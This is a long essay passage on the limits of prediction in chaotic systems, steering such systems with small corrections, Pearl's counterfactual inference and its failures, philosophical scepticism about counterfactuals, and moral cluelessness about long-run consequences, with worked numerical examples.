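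Some activity in the human brain is also chaotic, with a Lyapunov time (1/λ, the time in which an error grows about 2.7-fold) of less than a second. AI Impacts infers that even a perfect copy of someone's brain would stop matching the original within a second or so, which would make it harder to manipulate people by simulating them. But a forecast can last for many Lyapunov times. For Lorenz's equations, the Lyapunov time is 1.1 units, and the forecast in the example above lasted 12.7. If a copy of a brain began with errors of one part in a million, they would take about 14 Lyapunov times to grow as large as the signals themselves. That is still only seconds, so the argument holds for long-range prediction of exact brain activity. It applies less to behaviour, since someone whose brain activity is chaotic can still reliably take the 8:00 bus, and AI Impacts accepts that some of what people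 do is clearly predictable some of the time.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that people helped by narrower AI tools could compete with a superintelligent system at long-term goals, because detailed prediction fails over long periods and everyone must rely on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists scored higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts finds this unconvincing because good rules of thumb are hard to discover, so intelligence still helps, though each increase in it may help less. The Swedish figures could also reflect other skills that leaders need, such as charisma.

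Estimated limits on prediction also call for care because they may depend on the forecasting method. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note an earlier estimate that forecasting weather from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data, yet AI models now do it well with 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would find a past day like today and copy what came next, so it doesn't apply to better methods. The limit that follows from a Lyapunov exponent is firmer because it depends on how accurately we can measure the present, whatever forecasting method we use. But it applies only to chaotic systems, and only to their details. AI Impacts says that markets are probably chaotic to some extent, but that this is hard to prove.

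A clever pinball player can also do better without predicting further ahead. AI Impacts points out that she can react faster or choose shots that avoid the most chaotic parts of the table.

### Steering with small corrections

Someone who can keep measuring and correcting doesn't need to predict nearly as far ahead as someone who acts only once. With a Lyapunov exponent of 0.906, an error of 0.0001 grows to about 0.009 in 5 time units. A forecaster who measures again every 5 units, each time to within 0.0001, keeps her error from growing much beyond 0.009. If she measures only at the start, her forecast becomes useless within 15 time units.

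Measuring keeps her forecast close to what the system does, but to keep the system close to a chosen course, she also has to push it back. If the system could follow that course by itself and she can push accurately enough, she never needs to make a correction larger than about 0.009. AI Impacts notes that someone who wanted to control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, would have to adjust their actions every day.

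Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed in *Controlling Chaos* (1990) that tiny pushes can keep a chaotic system in a regular pattern. A chaotic system has many such patterns, but it soon drifts away from any it comes near. Their method is to wait until the system comes close to the pattern they want, and then make a small adjustment each time it starts to drift.

One of the simplest chaotic systems is a model of an insect population, similar to one that the biologist Robert May studied in the 1970s. If x is this year's population as a share of the largest possible one, next year's is

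x′ = r · x · (1 − x)

When the growth rate r is 3.9, the population jumps about chaotically. A population of exactly x = 0.7436 would stay the same every year, but a small difference from that value almost doubles each year and changes sign. Suppose the population is 0.7446, which is 0.001 too high. Left alone, it will be 0.0019 too low next year, and soon it will be jumping about again. If a manager raises r to 3.91 for that year, for instance by putting out a little more food, next year's population will be within 0.0001 of the target. She then repeats the calculation every year. If she can change r by no more than 0.05, she has to wait until the population comes within 0.005 of the target by chance, which typically takes about a hundred years.

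The manager needs an accurate count every year, a good model of the next year and the ability to act in time. She doesn't have to predict the population a decade ahead. If a disturbance pushes the population more than 0.005 from the target, she can't correct it and has to wait again until it comes back within that distance.

A single push can also have a large effect if someone chooses it carefully and only needs to predict a short time ahead. In 2012, Hurricane Sandy turned west off the American coast, came ashore and caused great damage. Hurricane Fiona, in 2022, took the more usual path north to Canada. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to the atmosphere that would have made Fiona behave like Sandy two days later. They used NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with learned corrections, and refined the changes over 1,000 rounds. The search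 rewarded low pressure near the place where Sandy had come ashore and penalised large changes to the starting conditions.

In the unaltered forecast, the storm was near Nova Scotia after two days, with a central pressure of 976 hectopascals (lower pressure means a stronger storm). In the altered one, it turned sharply west towards the American coast and its pressure fell to 919, well below Sandy's 940. The initial changes were small by the standards of weather, though far larger than any a butterfly could cause. They lowered the storm's initial pressure by 8 hectopascals, but their most important effect was on a trough in the jet stream that later merged with the hurricane. When Hakim and Agrawal changed only the hurricane and its surroundings, the result was close to the unaltered forecast, whereas changing only the rest of the atmosphere produced a weaker version of the altered storm, with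 a pressure of 954.

The researchers also ran 1,000 forecasts with random changes to the starting temperatures, about the same average size as the computed changes. None produced a storm remotely like the altered one. A random disturbance of this size would almost certainly have left Fiona on its way to Canada, while someone who knew exactly what to change could, in the model, have sent it to the United States. The search also worked for all four other hurricanes they tried, each of which became stronger than Sandy.

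Hakim and Agrawal describe the study as a proof of concept. Their model's grid squares are about 300 km wide, too coarse to show the core of a hurricane, so the changes to the jet stream may seem more important than they are. The unaltered forecast made Fiona far too weak, with a pressure of about 985 to 990 hPa for most of the first day and a half, when the real storm was at 930 to 935 hPa. Two finer versions of NeuralGCM gave a similar altered storm, with pressures of 927 and 929 hPa, but nobody had yet tried the same starting state in a detailed physics-based model. The search also began with the model's starting state known exactly, and there is no known way to move a trough in the jet stream deliberately.

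The study also does not show how likely such a storm is. Twelve hours before the end of the altered forecast, the air in the trough, about 5.5 km up, reached −22°C. In about sixty years of records for the same date and hour, two weather stations in Virginia have measured lows of −21°C and −20°C at that height.

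## Can we know what would have happened without the intervention?

In a simulation, researchers can run the same hurricane with and without a change. Outside a simulation, only one of the two happens, and someone has to work out what would have happened in the other. People often replace this counterfactual question about a single case with an easier one. They may look up what usually follows when someone chooses to act in a certain way, or estimate what would follow, on average, if everyone had to act that way.

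*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) calls the three questions "seeing", "doing" and "imagining", and gives an invented medical example in which the answers differ. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Resistant patients usually have high blood pressure, and doctors usually give a drug to patients with high blood pressure and withhold it from the rest. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70 per cent of resistant patients and 30 per cent of the others survive.

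| Question | Share who survive |
|---|---|
| Seeing: patients whose doctors gave them the drug | 74% |
| Seeing: patients whose doctors did not | 32% |
| Doing: all patients, if everyone got the drug | 25% |
| Doing: all patients, if nobody got it | 40% |
| Imagining: untreated patients who died, had they got the drug | 2% |
| Imagining: untreated patients who survived, had they got the drug | 11% |

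Giving everyone the drug would kill more people than giving it to nobody, although in the records treated patients survive more than twice as often as untreated ones. Treated patients do well mostly because they are resistant. The family of an untreated patient who died cannot learn from either comparison whether the drug would have saved him. Almost all such patients lacked resistance, so the drug would have saved only about 2 in 100 of them. It would also have killed 89 per cent of the untreated patients who survived, so the doctors were mostly right to withhold it.

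### Infer, change, recompute

The answers about individual patients come from a structural causal model, which consists of equations for how each variable depends on its causes and on unobserved background factors, plus probabilities for those background factors. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a three-step method for answering counterfactual questions with such a model.

Suppose a gardener's tomato crop in kilograms, Y, depends on how many bags of fertiliser she uses, X, and on everything else about her garden, U, such as soil and sunshine:

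Y = 2X + U

She used one bag and picked 5 kg. What would she have picked without fertiliser?

1. Infer the background factors, which Pearl calls abduction. Since 5 = 2 × 1 + U, U must be 3.
2. Change the step, which he calls action. Set X to 0 and leave U and the equation as they are.
3. Recompute, which he calls prediction. Y = 2 × 0 + 3 = 3 kg.

If U averages 1 across all gardens, gardens without fertiliser produce 1 kg on average. Her garden would have produced 3 kg without it because its soil and sunshine are better than most, which we know only from this year's crop.

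*Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) gives an example in which taking account of what actually happened changes the answer. A fire needs both a lit match and oxygen. Suppose a room has either both or neither, with equal probability. If experimenters struck matches in rooms picked at random, half the rooms would catch fire. But a room that is not on fire must lack oxygen, so striking a match there would not have started a fire.

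The evidence usually fits several values of U. The recipe then gives a probability for each possible answer, as it did for the untreated patients.

An analyst with the wrong equation may not notice. If the gardener believes that Y = 5X + U, she infers from the same crop that U = 0. When she recomputes the crop with one bag, she gets 5 kg, so her equation seems to fit. But without fertiliser it gives 0 kg instead of 3 kg. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) applies the three steps to measurements taken over time, and points out that with no intervention they reproduce the recorded path perfectly. This would happen even with a bad model, because the inferred background factors make up for the equations' errors.

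### An error of one thousandth

Even with the right equation, a small error in inferring the starting point can make the prediction useless. For example, suppose a rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part at each step, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4 and then 0.8. To work out where the number would be after ten steps if it had started 0.1 higher, someone first has to infer where it really started. If she is off by 0.001, her error doubles at each step and reaches 1.024 after ten, which is more than the whole range from 0 to 1. She then can't learn anything from her calculation about where the number would have been.

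Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2025), in *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails*, tested the recipe on three systems whose equations they knew. Two are chaotic: Lorenz's three equations for a heated fluid, and the Rössler system, a similar set of three. The other is logistic growth, in which a population rises and then levels off. (Unlike the yearly insect model, this version changes smoothly and is not chaotic.)

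They simulated each system with random disturbances and kept only noisy measurements of its path. They then used a particle filter, a method that tries many candidate values and gives more weight to those that fit the measurements. They used 200 candidate sets of parameters, the constants in the equations, and 200 candidate states for each set. A second pass improved the estimates by using later measurements as well. They now had estimates of the path, the parameters and the disturbances, which completed Pearl's first step.

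Next, they changed the starting point, raising one variable by 0.0001 in the chaotic systems and the starting population from 10 to 20 in logistic growth, where the limit was 100. They recomputed the path with the inferred disturbances under three assumptions about the parameters, and compared each result with a reference path from the same changed start. For the Lorenz system, the recomputed and reference paths diverged as follows.

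| Parameters in the recomputed path | Paths part at about | In the system's time units |
|---|---|---|
| True values | Step 500 | 25 |
| Best estimates | Step 300 | 15 |
| Values sampled from the plausible range | Step 10 | 0.5 |

The Rössler paths also diverged. Logistic growth stayed close to its reference path, although its starting point had changed far more. A population that starts too high or too low approaches the same limit, so an error in its starting value shrinks over time. With sampled parameters, the logistic model's predictions spread out, but the population settled by about step 1,000 and the errors remained tolerable.

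In all three systems, Aalaila and colleagues had a good estimate of what actually happened, which they could keep correcting with measurements of the system's actual path. Nobody can measure a path the system never took, so errors in the estimate of that path keep growing. A model that fits what happened well may therefore still be wrong about what would have happened.

The step numbers are less reliable. Aalaila and colleagues read them off plots, and their reference path contains no random disturbances, while the recomputed paths contain the inferred ones. If the start had really been different, the same disturbances would still have occurred, so even a perfect calculation would eventually have looked wrong against this reference. *DoTime* (2026), which generates test problems for such methods, therefore computes the exact counterfactual with the same noise as the factual run. The comparison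 between the three assumptions is more reliable, because the reference was the same each time. It suggests that modest uncertainty about the parameters can make a counterfactual useless almost at once. In practice the uncertainty is often greater, because the form of the equations is uncertain too.

Outside a simulation, there is usually no record of what would have happened without the intervention. For such cases, *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models* (2026), a study of AI forecasting models, scores a model's forecast of what did happen and checks how much worse the forecast gets when the model is given the wrong future inputs. If it gets no worse, the model isn't using those inputs and can't be right about the effect of changing them. A model that passes this check may still get the size of the effect wrong.

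*Conditionally Identifiable Latent Representation for Multivariate Time Series with Structural Dynamics* (2026) tested a model that had learned its background factors from data, in a setting where the true outcome of an intervention was known. The model's predictions of that outcome were less accurate than assuming the intervention did nothing. The learned factors matched the real ones only roughly, with a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7.

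*When is a System Discoverable from Data?* (2025) concentrates on chaotic systems because their paths can rule out every candidate equation but one. The laws of a chaotic system may therefore be easier to discover than those of a non-chaotic one, but someone who knows those laws still can't compute very far ahead what would have happened without the intervention.

### Is there a fact to be known?

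So far we have assumed that a right answer exists, even if no one can calculate it. Some philosophers doubt this. The standard accounts of counterfactuals come from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, and Hájek notes in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* that philosophers accept this approach unusually widely. In Lewis's version, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if, among the possible worlds where A happens, C happens in all those most similar to ours.

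In 1979 Lewis proposed using a "small miracle" to decide which worlds are most similar to ours. To judge what would have happened if the traveller had caught the 8:00 bus, we keep history as it was until shortly before she missed it. We then suppose that a tiny violation of the laws of nature gets her to the stop in time, after which the laws hold again. Pearl describes his second step similarly, as bending the course of history as little as possible.

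Hájek (2024) argues in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* that most counterfactuals are false. Suppose a man helps an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub. If coin tosses are a matter of chance, then among the possible worlds most similar to ours in which he went to the pub, the next coin toss comes up heads in some and tails in others. So it is false that the coin would have come up heads if he had gone to the pub, and the same is true for tails.

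*Most Counterfactuals are False* (2007), a blog post about an earlier paper by Hájek, sets out the argument against claims of the form "if A had happened, C would have happened". If there is any chance that A would happen without C, then C might not have happened, so it is false that it would have. Since nearly everything involves some chance, few counterfactuals are true.

Even in a deterministic world, "if he had gone to the pub" doesn't settle what would have happened, because it leaves open how he would have gone. He could have walked in a millisecond earlier or later, and a difference that small may lead to a different future. *Unspecific antecedents* gives the example "If it had rained, the match would have been cancelled." This seems to imply that heavy rain would have cancelled the match. If it implies the same for every kind of rain, it is false, because a few drops would not have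 stopped play.

Describing the act more exactly creates a new problem, which Hájek calls clumsiness. Nobody can choose to enter a pub at a particular millisecond, so an act described that precisely is not a real option. Even that description covers only one man's arrival, while the future also depends on the rest of the world.

On one view, an act is right if it would have better consequences than any alternative. An act that nobody performs has no consequences, so the view depends on claims about what its consequences would have been. If such claims about the long run are never true, the view can't even rank donating to Oxfam above going on a killing spree. Hájek considers that absurd and concludes that the view needs restating.

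One way to resist the argument is to hold, as Stalnaker does, that claims about the untossed coin are indeterminate, but Hájek says this would cause the same trouble. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, instead proposes that there are facts about what would have happened that nothing else explains and nobody can observe. On his view, one of the two claims about the coin may well be true, though we can't know which. Hájek rejects this in *Contra counterfactism*. He complains elsewhere that it requires infinitely many mysterious facts, and that we can never check a claim about an untossed coin, whereas we can check a prediction by waiting.

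Hájek's argument is much more convincing for exact or distant outcomes than for ordinary ones. He thinks it is false even that the man would have had fun at the pub, and admits that this goes against common sense. Loewenstein (2020), in *Heim Sequences and Why Most Unqualified 'Would'-Counterfactuals are Not True*, reaches a similar conclusion, but only about unqualified claims. The two-step argument does not refute "He would probably have had fun", because a small chance of a fight does not make that claim false.

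Whether a chance event would have turned out the same is also disputed. Suppose you decline to bet on heads, and the coin then lands heads. Most people would say that you would have won if you had bet. Hájek replies that placing the bet would have slightly disturbed everything nearby, including the toss. His reply doesn't apply if the coin was already lying under a cup when you declined. If the toss came later, the answer depends on what we hold fixed, and a structural causal model holds the background factors fixed by assumption. *What is a counterfactual?*, an introduction on LessWrong, makes this point about dice games, where answering a counterfactual question requires knowing whether the player would have got "the same" roll.

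### Probabilities are enough for choosing

Hájek's solution is to judge acts by their expected value, using the chance each outcome would have if someone performed the act. The right act is the one with the highest expected value. Suppose a psychopath considers wiring up a device that will destroy the world if a coin lands heads. It isn't true that billions of people would die if he did, because the coin might land tails, but a one-in-two chance of killing them is enough to condemn the act.

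An act that nobody performs has no consequences, but each possible outcome still has some chance of happening given that act. Small details affect these chances much less than they affect the outcomes. The way someone flicks a coin decides how it lands, but the chance of heads remains one half. Hájek gives the example of a board on which balls bounce down through rows of pegs. Nobody can predict where one ball will land, but releasing the balls further to the left moves the whole pile left. Similarly, someone can know that driving into a city after the rush hour rather than during it shortens the expected journey, without knowing how long either journey would take.

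The action value Q(s, a) is an expected value of this kind, so it doesn't require a fact about what would have happened on one particular morning. Hájek concedes that in many cases a person's probabilities are too vague to rank two acts. Philosophers disagree about how often that happens when the consequences reach far into the future.

### What a randomised trial leaves open

A randomised trial assigns treatment at random, so doctors' choices and patients' health don't affect who gets it. Background factors such as resistance are equally common in both groups, apart from chance differences. The difference between the groups' results estimates the average effect, E[Y₁] − E[Y₀], where Y₁ is a patient's outcome with the treatment and Y₀ is the same patient's outcome without it. A trial of the drug in the first example would have shown the true survival rates of 25 and 40 per cent.

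In a trial, we never observe both Y₁ (the outcome with treatment) and Y₀ (the outcome without it) for the same patient. Bareinboim and colleagues show why this matters with two models of a treatment, each with two equally common types of patient.

| | Type A | Type B | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, with treatment | Recovers | Dies | 50% |
| Model 1, without treatment | Recovers | Dies | 50% |
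| Model 2, with treatment | Recovers | Dies | 50% |
| Model 2, without treatment | Dies | Recovers | 50% |

In either model, a trial of any size finds no average effect. A patient who took the treatment and died must be type B. Under model 1 she would have died without it too, but under model 2 the treatment killed her.

Pearl describes a game with the same structure as model 2. A player guesses how a fair coin will land, winning a dollar if she is right and losing one if she is wrong. Guessing heads and guessing tails are equally good on average, but a player who wins knows that the other guess would have lost.

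Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every structural causal model, another model gives the same results in every possible experiment but a different answer to some counterfactual question. The probability of picking an exception at random is zero, though exceptions exist. When a switch always turns on a light, for example, experiments answer every counterfactual question.

Researchers who want an answer for an individual therefore have to add assumptions. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) gives conditions under which data determine a single counterfactual answer that preserves ranks, meaning that a patient who does better than most with a treatment would also have done better than most without it. Assuming that ranks are preserved would rule out model 2, in which the treatment reverses the order,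 but the trial gives no reason to rule it out. *CEPAE* (2026) cites a proof that such counterfactuals can't in general be recovered exactly when several background factors are at work, but adds that an approximate answer may be good enough for some purposes.

Trials do at least limit the possible answers. Suppose that 30 of every 100 people who take a drug fall ill, compared with 20 of every 100 who don't. The drug may have caused only 10 of the 30 illnesses, while the other 20 people would have fallen ill anyway. Or it may have caused all 30 and prevented illness in 20 others who took it. So if a patient took the drug and fell ill, and we know nothing else about her, the probability that she would have stayed well without it is between a third and 1.

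Pearl notes that courts award damages when it is more likely than not that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's act. A trial with these results can't settle that question. Pearl and his colleague Tian derived the tightest limits that trials and ordinary records can give together, which are sometimes narrower than the limits from a trial alone. If the drug had raised the rate of illness from 20 to 45 per cent, it would have caused at least 25 of every 45 illnesses among those who took it. That is more than half, so the patient could win her case even if nobody knew how the drug works.

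## Do unforeseeable effects cancel out when we decide?

An expected value is supposed to count every possible consequence, including those nobody could foresee. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that distant consequences leave us with almost no idea which acts are right. He was criticizing consequentialism, the view that an act is right if its consequences are better than those of any alternative. *Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) points out that the problem extends beyond consequentialism, because any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

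In *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, Shiller quotes the story Lenman used. In 100 BC, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit called Richard kills everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Hitler's victims died partly because Richard spared her. A family tree has 2¹⁰⁰ places a hundred generations back, far more than the number of people then alive, so the same people must fill many places. Shiller infers from this that most people of Angie's time who had any descendants in the twentieth century were also ancestors of Hitler.

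The argument runs roughly as follows in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009):

1. Many acts, including ones that seem trivial, affect who is later born.
2. Through those people the acts affect so much else that their foreseeable consequences are a drop in the ocean.
3. Consequentialism holds that the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
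4. So if consequentialism is true, we can hardly ever tell whether an act is right, even when the act is Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust.
5. We can tell that Hitler acted wrongly, so consequentialism is false.

### How a short delay changes who is born

Suppose the traveller takes the 8:10 bus, and the driver waits five seconds while she looks for her ticket. Everyone on the bus arrives slightly later, as do the drivers stuck behind it. They then cross roads and run into acquaintances at different moments, which delays or hurries other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day. Greaves, who uses the example of helping an old lady across the road, notes that a delay of a few seconds is overwhelmingly likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg. The couple then have a different child, and everything this child does, in place of what the other would have done,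 is a consequence of the delay.

Shiller estimates that the number of changed births at least doubles with each generation. Doubling from one gives about a thousand after ten generations and a million after twenty, not counting the effects on strangers whom these people delay.

Early consequentialists hoped that unforeseeable effects would fade. G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that they spread out into trivial changes, and J. J. C. Smart later compared them to ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that an act changes the identities of more and more people over time, and that the difference between two people's whole lives usually matters more than whether one old lady had help crossing a road.

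Shiller thinks the effects do fade, in a different sense, if some events are genuinely random. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a pack before a fair shuffle does not change the probability of drawing any particular card afterwards. Two thousand years of chance events might shuffle history in the same way. Richard's mercy made it possible for Hitler himself to be born, but it may have barely changed the probability of someone like Hitler.

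This reply is promising, but it works only if there is genuine chance in nature, which Shiller admits is unclear, and if the remaining shifts in probability are extremely small. If saving one person adds a one-in-a-million chance of a war that kills ten million people, the expected loss is ten lives, against the one life saved.

### The total does not cancel, but the expectation can

As the number of good and bad effects grows, their average settles near zero, but their total doesn't. Suppose an act has a million further effects, each independent of the others and equally likely to save a life or end one. The total has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1,000 lives, because the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of effects. The chance of an exact balance is less than one in a thousand. Greaves uses this result, from the theory of random walks, to reject the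 idea that unforeseeable effects actually cancel out.

Now suppose that act A will foreseeably save one more life than act B, and that the difference between all their other effects has this mean and standard deviation. The probability that A has the better total outcome is

Φ(1/1,000) ≈ 0.5004

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. Lenman is therefore right that we can do hardly better than guess which act will turn out best. Even if A saved 100 more lives, the probability would be only 0.54. But the expected advantage of A in the original case is 1 + 0 = 1 life, exactly what it would have been without the unforeseeable effects.

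Lenman objects that a reason so small beside the unknown stakes must be very weak. In a forum post that shares Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies that high stakes we cannot see do not undermine ordinary judgements of expected value. The MIT notes make a similar point, that a human life doesn't lose value because other lives are also at stake. Suppose someone is choosing between tickets for two lotteries with the same odds and prizes, and one ticket has a ten-pound note pinned to it. Which ticket turns out to be worth more will almost certainly depend on the prizes, but she should still take the one with the note.

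Lenman also objects, as the MIT notes report, that consequentialists presumably follow expected value because it brings better results, but nobody can know which acts bring better results. *Clues for Consequentialists* (Burch-Brown 2014) replies that this is too pessimistic for statistical reasons. We may know little about a single act and still have good reason to believe that a pattern of action tends to have better consequences. In the example, if a million people each choose A, and the unknown effects of their choices are independent, the expected gain is a million lives with a standard deviation of a million. There is then about an 84 per cent probability that they do more good together than if they had all chosen B.

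The statistical reply works only if the unknown effects average out to zero. If saving a life has a systematic long-run effect, repeating the act a million times makes that effect a million times larger. The acts also all affect the same future, so their effects may not be independent.

Chappell adds that even if we had no guidance, that would not refute consequentialism. What matters is a separate question from whether we can reliably bring it about. A woman at a fork in the road who doesn't know which way leads to her boat still has no reason to think that catching it doesn't matter.

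### Does ignorance mean even odds?

The lottery comparison assumes that the unknown effects of A and B have the same mean. The usual justification is the principle of indifference, under which we should consider several possibilities equally likely if our evidence favours none of them over the others. For example, if all we know about a coin is that someone is about to toss it, we should give heads a probability of one half.

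The principle contradicts itself if it is stated without limits. Greaves gives the example of a book that someone is about to take from a shelf. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", red gets a probability of 1/2, but if we list ten colours, it gets 1/10. With continuous quantities, it may be unclear even on reflection which way of describing the possibilities is the natural one. Suppose a driver covered 60 km in between one and two hours. If every duration in that range is equally likely, the probability that she took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. But her average speed was between 30 and 60 km/h, and if every speed in that range is equally likely, the probability that she averaged more than 40 km/h, which is the same event, is 2/3.

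Many philosophers have given up the principle for this reason, and Lenman rejects its use here. Greaves thinks that abandoning it entirely goes too far. Medical statisticians commonly start from a "flat" prior that favours no hypothesis, so someone who refused all such reasoning would have no grounds for believing a doctor about test results. The contradictions show only that the principle needs restrictions, and nobody yet knows how to state them in general.

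She argues that the old lady is a clear case where it applies. We can tell a story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century. But we can tell an exactly matching story in which not helping her leads to the dictator, and nothing makes one more plausible than the other. Matching stories cancel in the expected value, whatever probability we give to each pair. (Greaves assumes that there is a fact about what would have followed from each act, which Hájek doubts, but the argument about probabilities doesn't depend on it.)

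This seems right to me as far as the stories match, but it leaves open how often they do.

### Reasons on both sides

Greaves calls the old lady's case simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, by contrast, we have some reason to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would tend to be substantially better than those of the other, we also have some reason to think the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

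Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. When she wrote, the standard estimate of its cost-effectiveness counted only the deaths it prevented among children under five. But those children will grow up and have children themselves, and lower child mortality also affects how many children other families have. The effect on population may be larger than the direct benefit, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. The argument that the world has too many people and the argument that it has too few are not symmetrical, so they do not cancel out. Governments may also do less for public health when outsiders pay for it.

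Suppose the average long-run effect of saving a life could be anywhere from −50 to +80 lives, and the evidence favours no figure in that range. Adding the life itself makes the range −49 to +81, so we can't tell whether saving it is better than not saving it. The two options aren't tied either. If they were, saving one more person as well would make saving better, but here it would only shift the range to between −48 and +82 (if the extra person had no long-run effects).

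Someone could take the middle of the range, +15, and act on that. Greaves takes seriously the sceptical view that a rational person simply settles on some probabilities and that no further problem remains. She also explores the alternative of holding a whole set of probabilities, each compatible with the evidence. One rule for such a set permits an act unless another act does better on every member of the set. Here it would permit both acts, which makes the choice look as harmless as picking one of two identical apples. She prefers to say that it is indeterminate which act is permissible, because this better explains why people find such choices uncomfortable.

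She is not sure how deep the problem goes, though. Decisions about which degree course to choose, whether to have children and whether to give up caffeine all meet her three conditions, yet most people make them without feeling paralysed.

### Which kind is a change of plan?

A change to a carefully made plan may involve both kinds of cluelessness. The traveller's choice between the earlier and later bus affects who is born in the next century, but nothing suggests that either set of people would be better. Her cluelessness about this effect is simple, so the expected loss from taking the later bus is still the one calculated from her meeting.

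Suppose instead that a government has spent ten years planning a dam, and a new minister moves it to another valley. A town will grow up near one site and not the other, and farming, migration and relations with the country downstream will develop differently. This looks like complex cluelessness, because there are reasons on both sides. The years of study are a reason to trust the original site, but the planners' model may be poor at predicting effects several decades away, they probably overrated the plan they chose, and the minister may know something they didn't.

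The study arguably bears only on effects the planners foresaw, and the other effects may still be symmetrical between the valleys. That is plausible for the weather on a given day in 2090, but less so for the growth of towns, where there are general reasons to expect one outcome over another, even if the plan left them out.

Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, distinguishes sensitive causes from insensitive ones. A cause is sensitive if small changes in the surrounding conditions would have stopped it from having its effect, and insensitive otherwise. Pressing a switch lights a lamp whatever the weather, so it is an insensitive cause. Helping the old lady is a sensitive cause of a particular child's birth, because the birth also depended on countless other things happening exactly as they did. Friederich argues that cluelessness is usually simple when we have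 reason to expect only sensitive effects, and usually complex when we suspect insensitive ones. By this test, our cluelessness about the five-second delay is simple, while our cluelessness about the dam is probably complex.

Friederich says the test has exceptions. In his example of the woman at the unmarked fork, whether she catches her boat depends reliably on which road she takes, yet her cluelessness is simple because nothing favours either road. He also points out that even the old lady's case is not perfectly symmetrical, since someone who helps her is more likely to become her friend. He therefore counts a case as simple if there is no reason to expect the unforeseeable consequences of either act to be substantially better than those of the other.

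That makes the boundary a matter of degree, and careful thought will reveal some systematic effect of almost any act. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* goes further and argues that Greaves's distinction fails, so cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If so, even the traveller can't ignore the people who will be born because of the bus she takes.

### Leaving out what we are clueless about

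Many people would buy the bednets anyway, because they expect the nets to save children and can only guess at the long-run effects. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) tries to turn this intuition into a rule. Its example, adapted from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, compares donating to buy bednets with donating to grant a critically ill child's wish.

| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Critically ill child | The future, if resources run out | The future, if they don't |
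|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| A wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

If we fund the wish, the probability that resources run out is 0.3. If we fund the bednets, it could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8, because the population would be larger. The wish then has an expected value of 6 and the bednets have one between −60 and 15, so we can't say which is better overall. Bracketing leaves out the future, where we can't tell which donation is better, and compares the remaining effects, on which the bednets are ahead by 10 to 1.

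In the simplest version, which Kollin and colleagues call bottom-up bracketing, we consider each affected person separately and leave out everyone for whom the better act is unclear. This can lead us to choose an act that is certain to be worse. Suppose act A gives Ann a benefit of 1 and act B gives her nothing. A also gives 10 to either Ben or Cara, and B gives 20 to the other, but we have no idea who would get which. We can't tell which act is better for Ben or which is better for Cara, so we leave them both out and choose A because it is better for Ann. Yet B always produces a total of 20, compared with 11 for A.

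Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing, which relies on the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear. Here all three people form such a group, and the rule favours B. In the donation example, the largest such group is the two children, so the rule still favours bednets.

Both versions can rank options in a circle. Suppose options A, B and C give Ann 2, 1 and 0 for certain, while Ben's result depends on an event whose probability is completely unknown. A gives Ben 2 if the event happens and 10 if it doesn't. B gives him 20 and 2 in those cases, and C gives him 10 and 20. It is unclear whether A or B is better for Ben, so we go by Ann's result, and A beats B. B beats C for the same reason. But C beats A, because whether or not the event happens, Ben gains more than Ann loses when we choose C over A.

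A person with circular rankings may accept a series of trades that leaves her with a slightly worse version of what she started with. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by looking at whole sequences of choices. They first rule out any that an ordinary comparison of all the consequences would reject, then apply bracketing only to the rest. They are not confident that this is the best solution, especially when one of the choices would provide new information about people who had been left out.

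The answer can also depend on how we divide up the effects. Kollin and colleagues allow the units to be people, parts of lives or regions of space and time. Take a change of policy that affects two towns, where X is an unknown amount between −10 and 10:

| | This decade | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First town | X | 1 − X | 1 |
| Second town | −1 − X | 0 | −1 − X |
| Total | −1 | 1 − X | −X |

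If we divide the effects by town, only the first town's total is clear, and it favours the change by 1. Dividing them by period instead leaves a clear total only for this decade, which is against the change by 1. To use bracketing, we therefore need a reason to prefer one division. The donation example is straightforward partly because the division is already given.

The philosopher Brian Hedden raises a more basic objection. He argues that when it is unclear which act is better for one person, the reasons concerning her are not evenly balanced, so a small reason concerning someone else need not decide between the acts. Kollin and colleagues reply that this assumes a way of weighing reasons that bracketing rejects. Their reply is fair, but it leaves the intuition about bednets as their main argument for bracketing.

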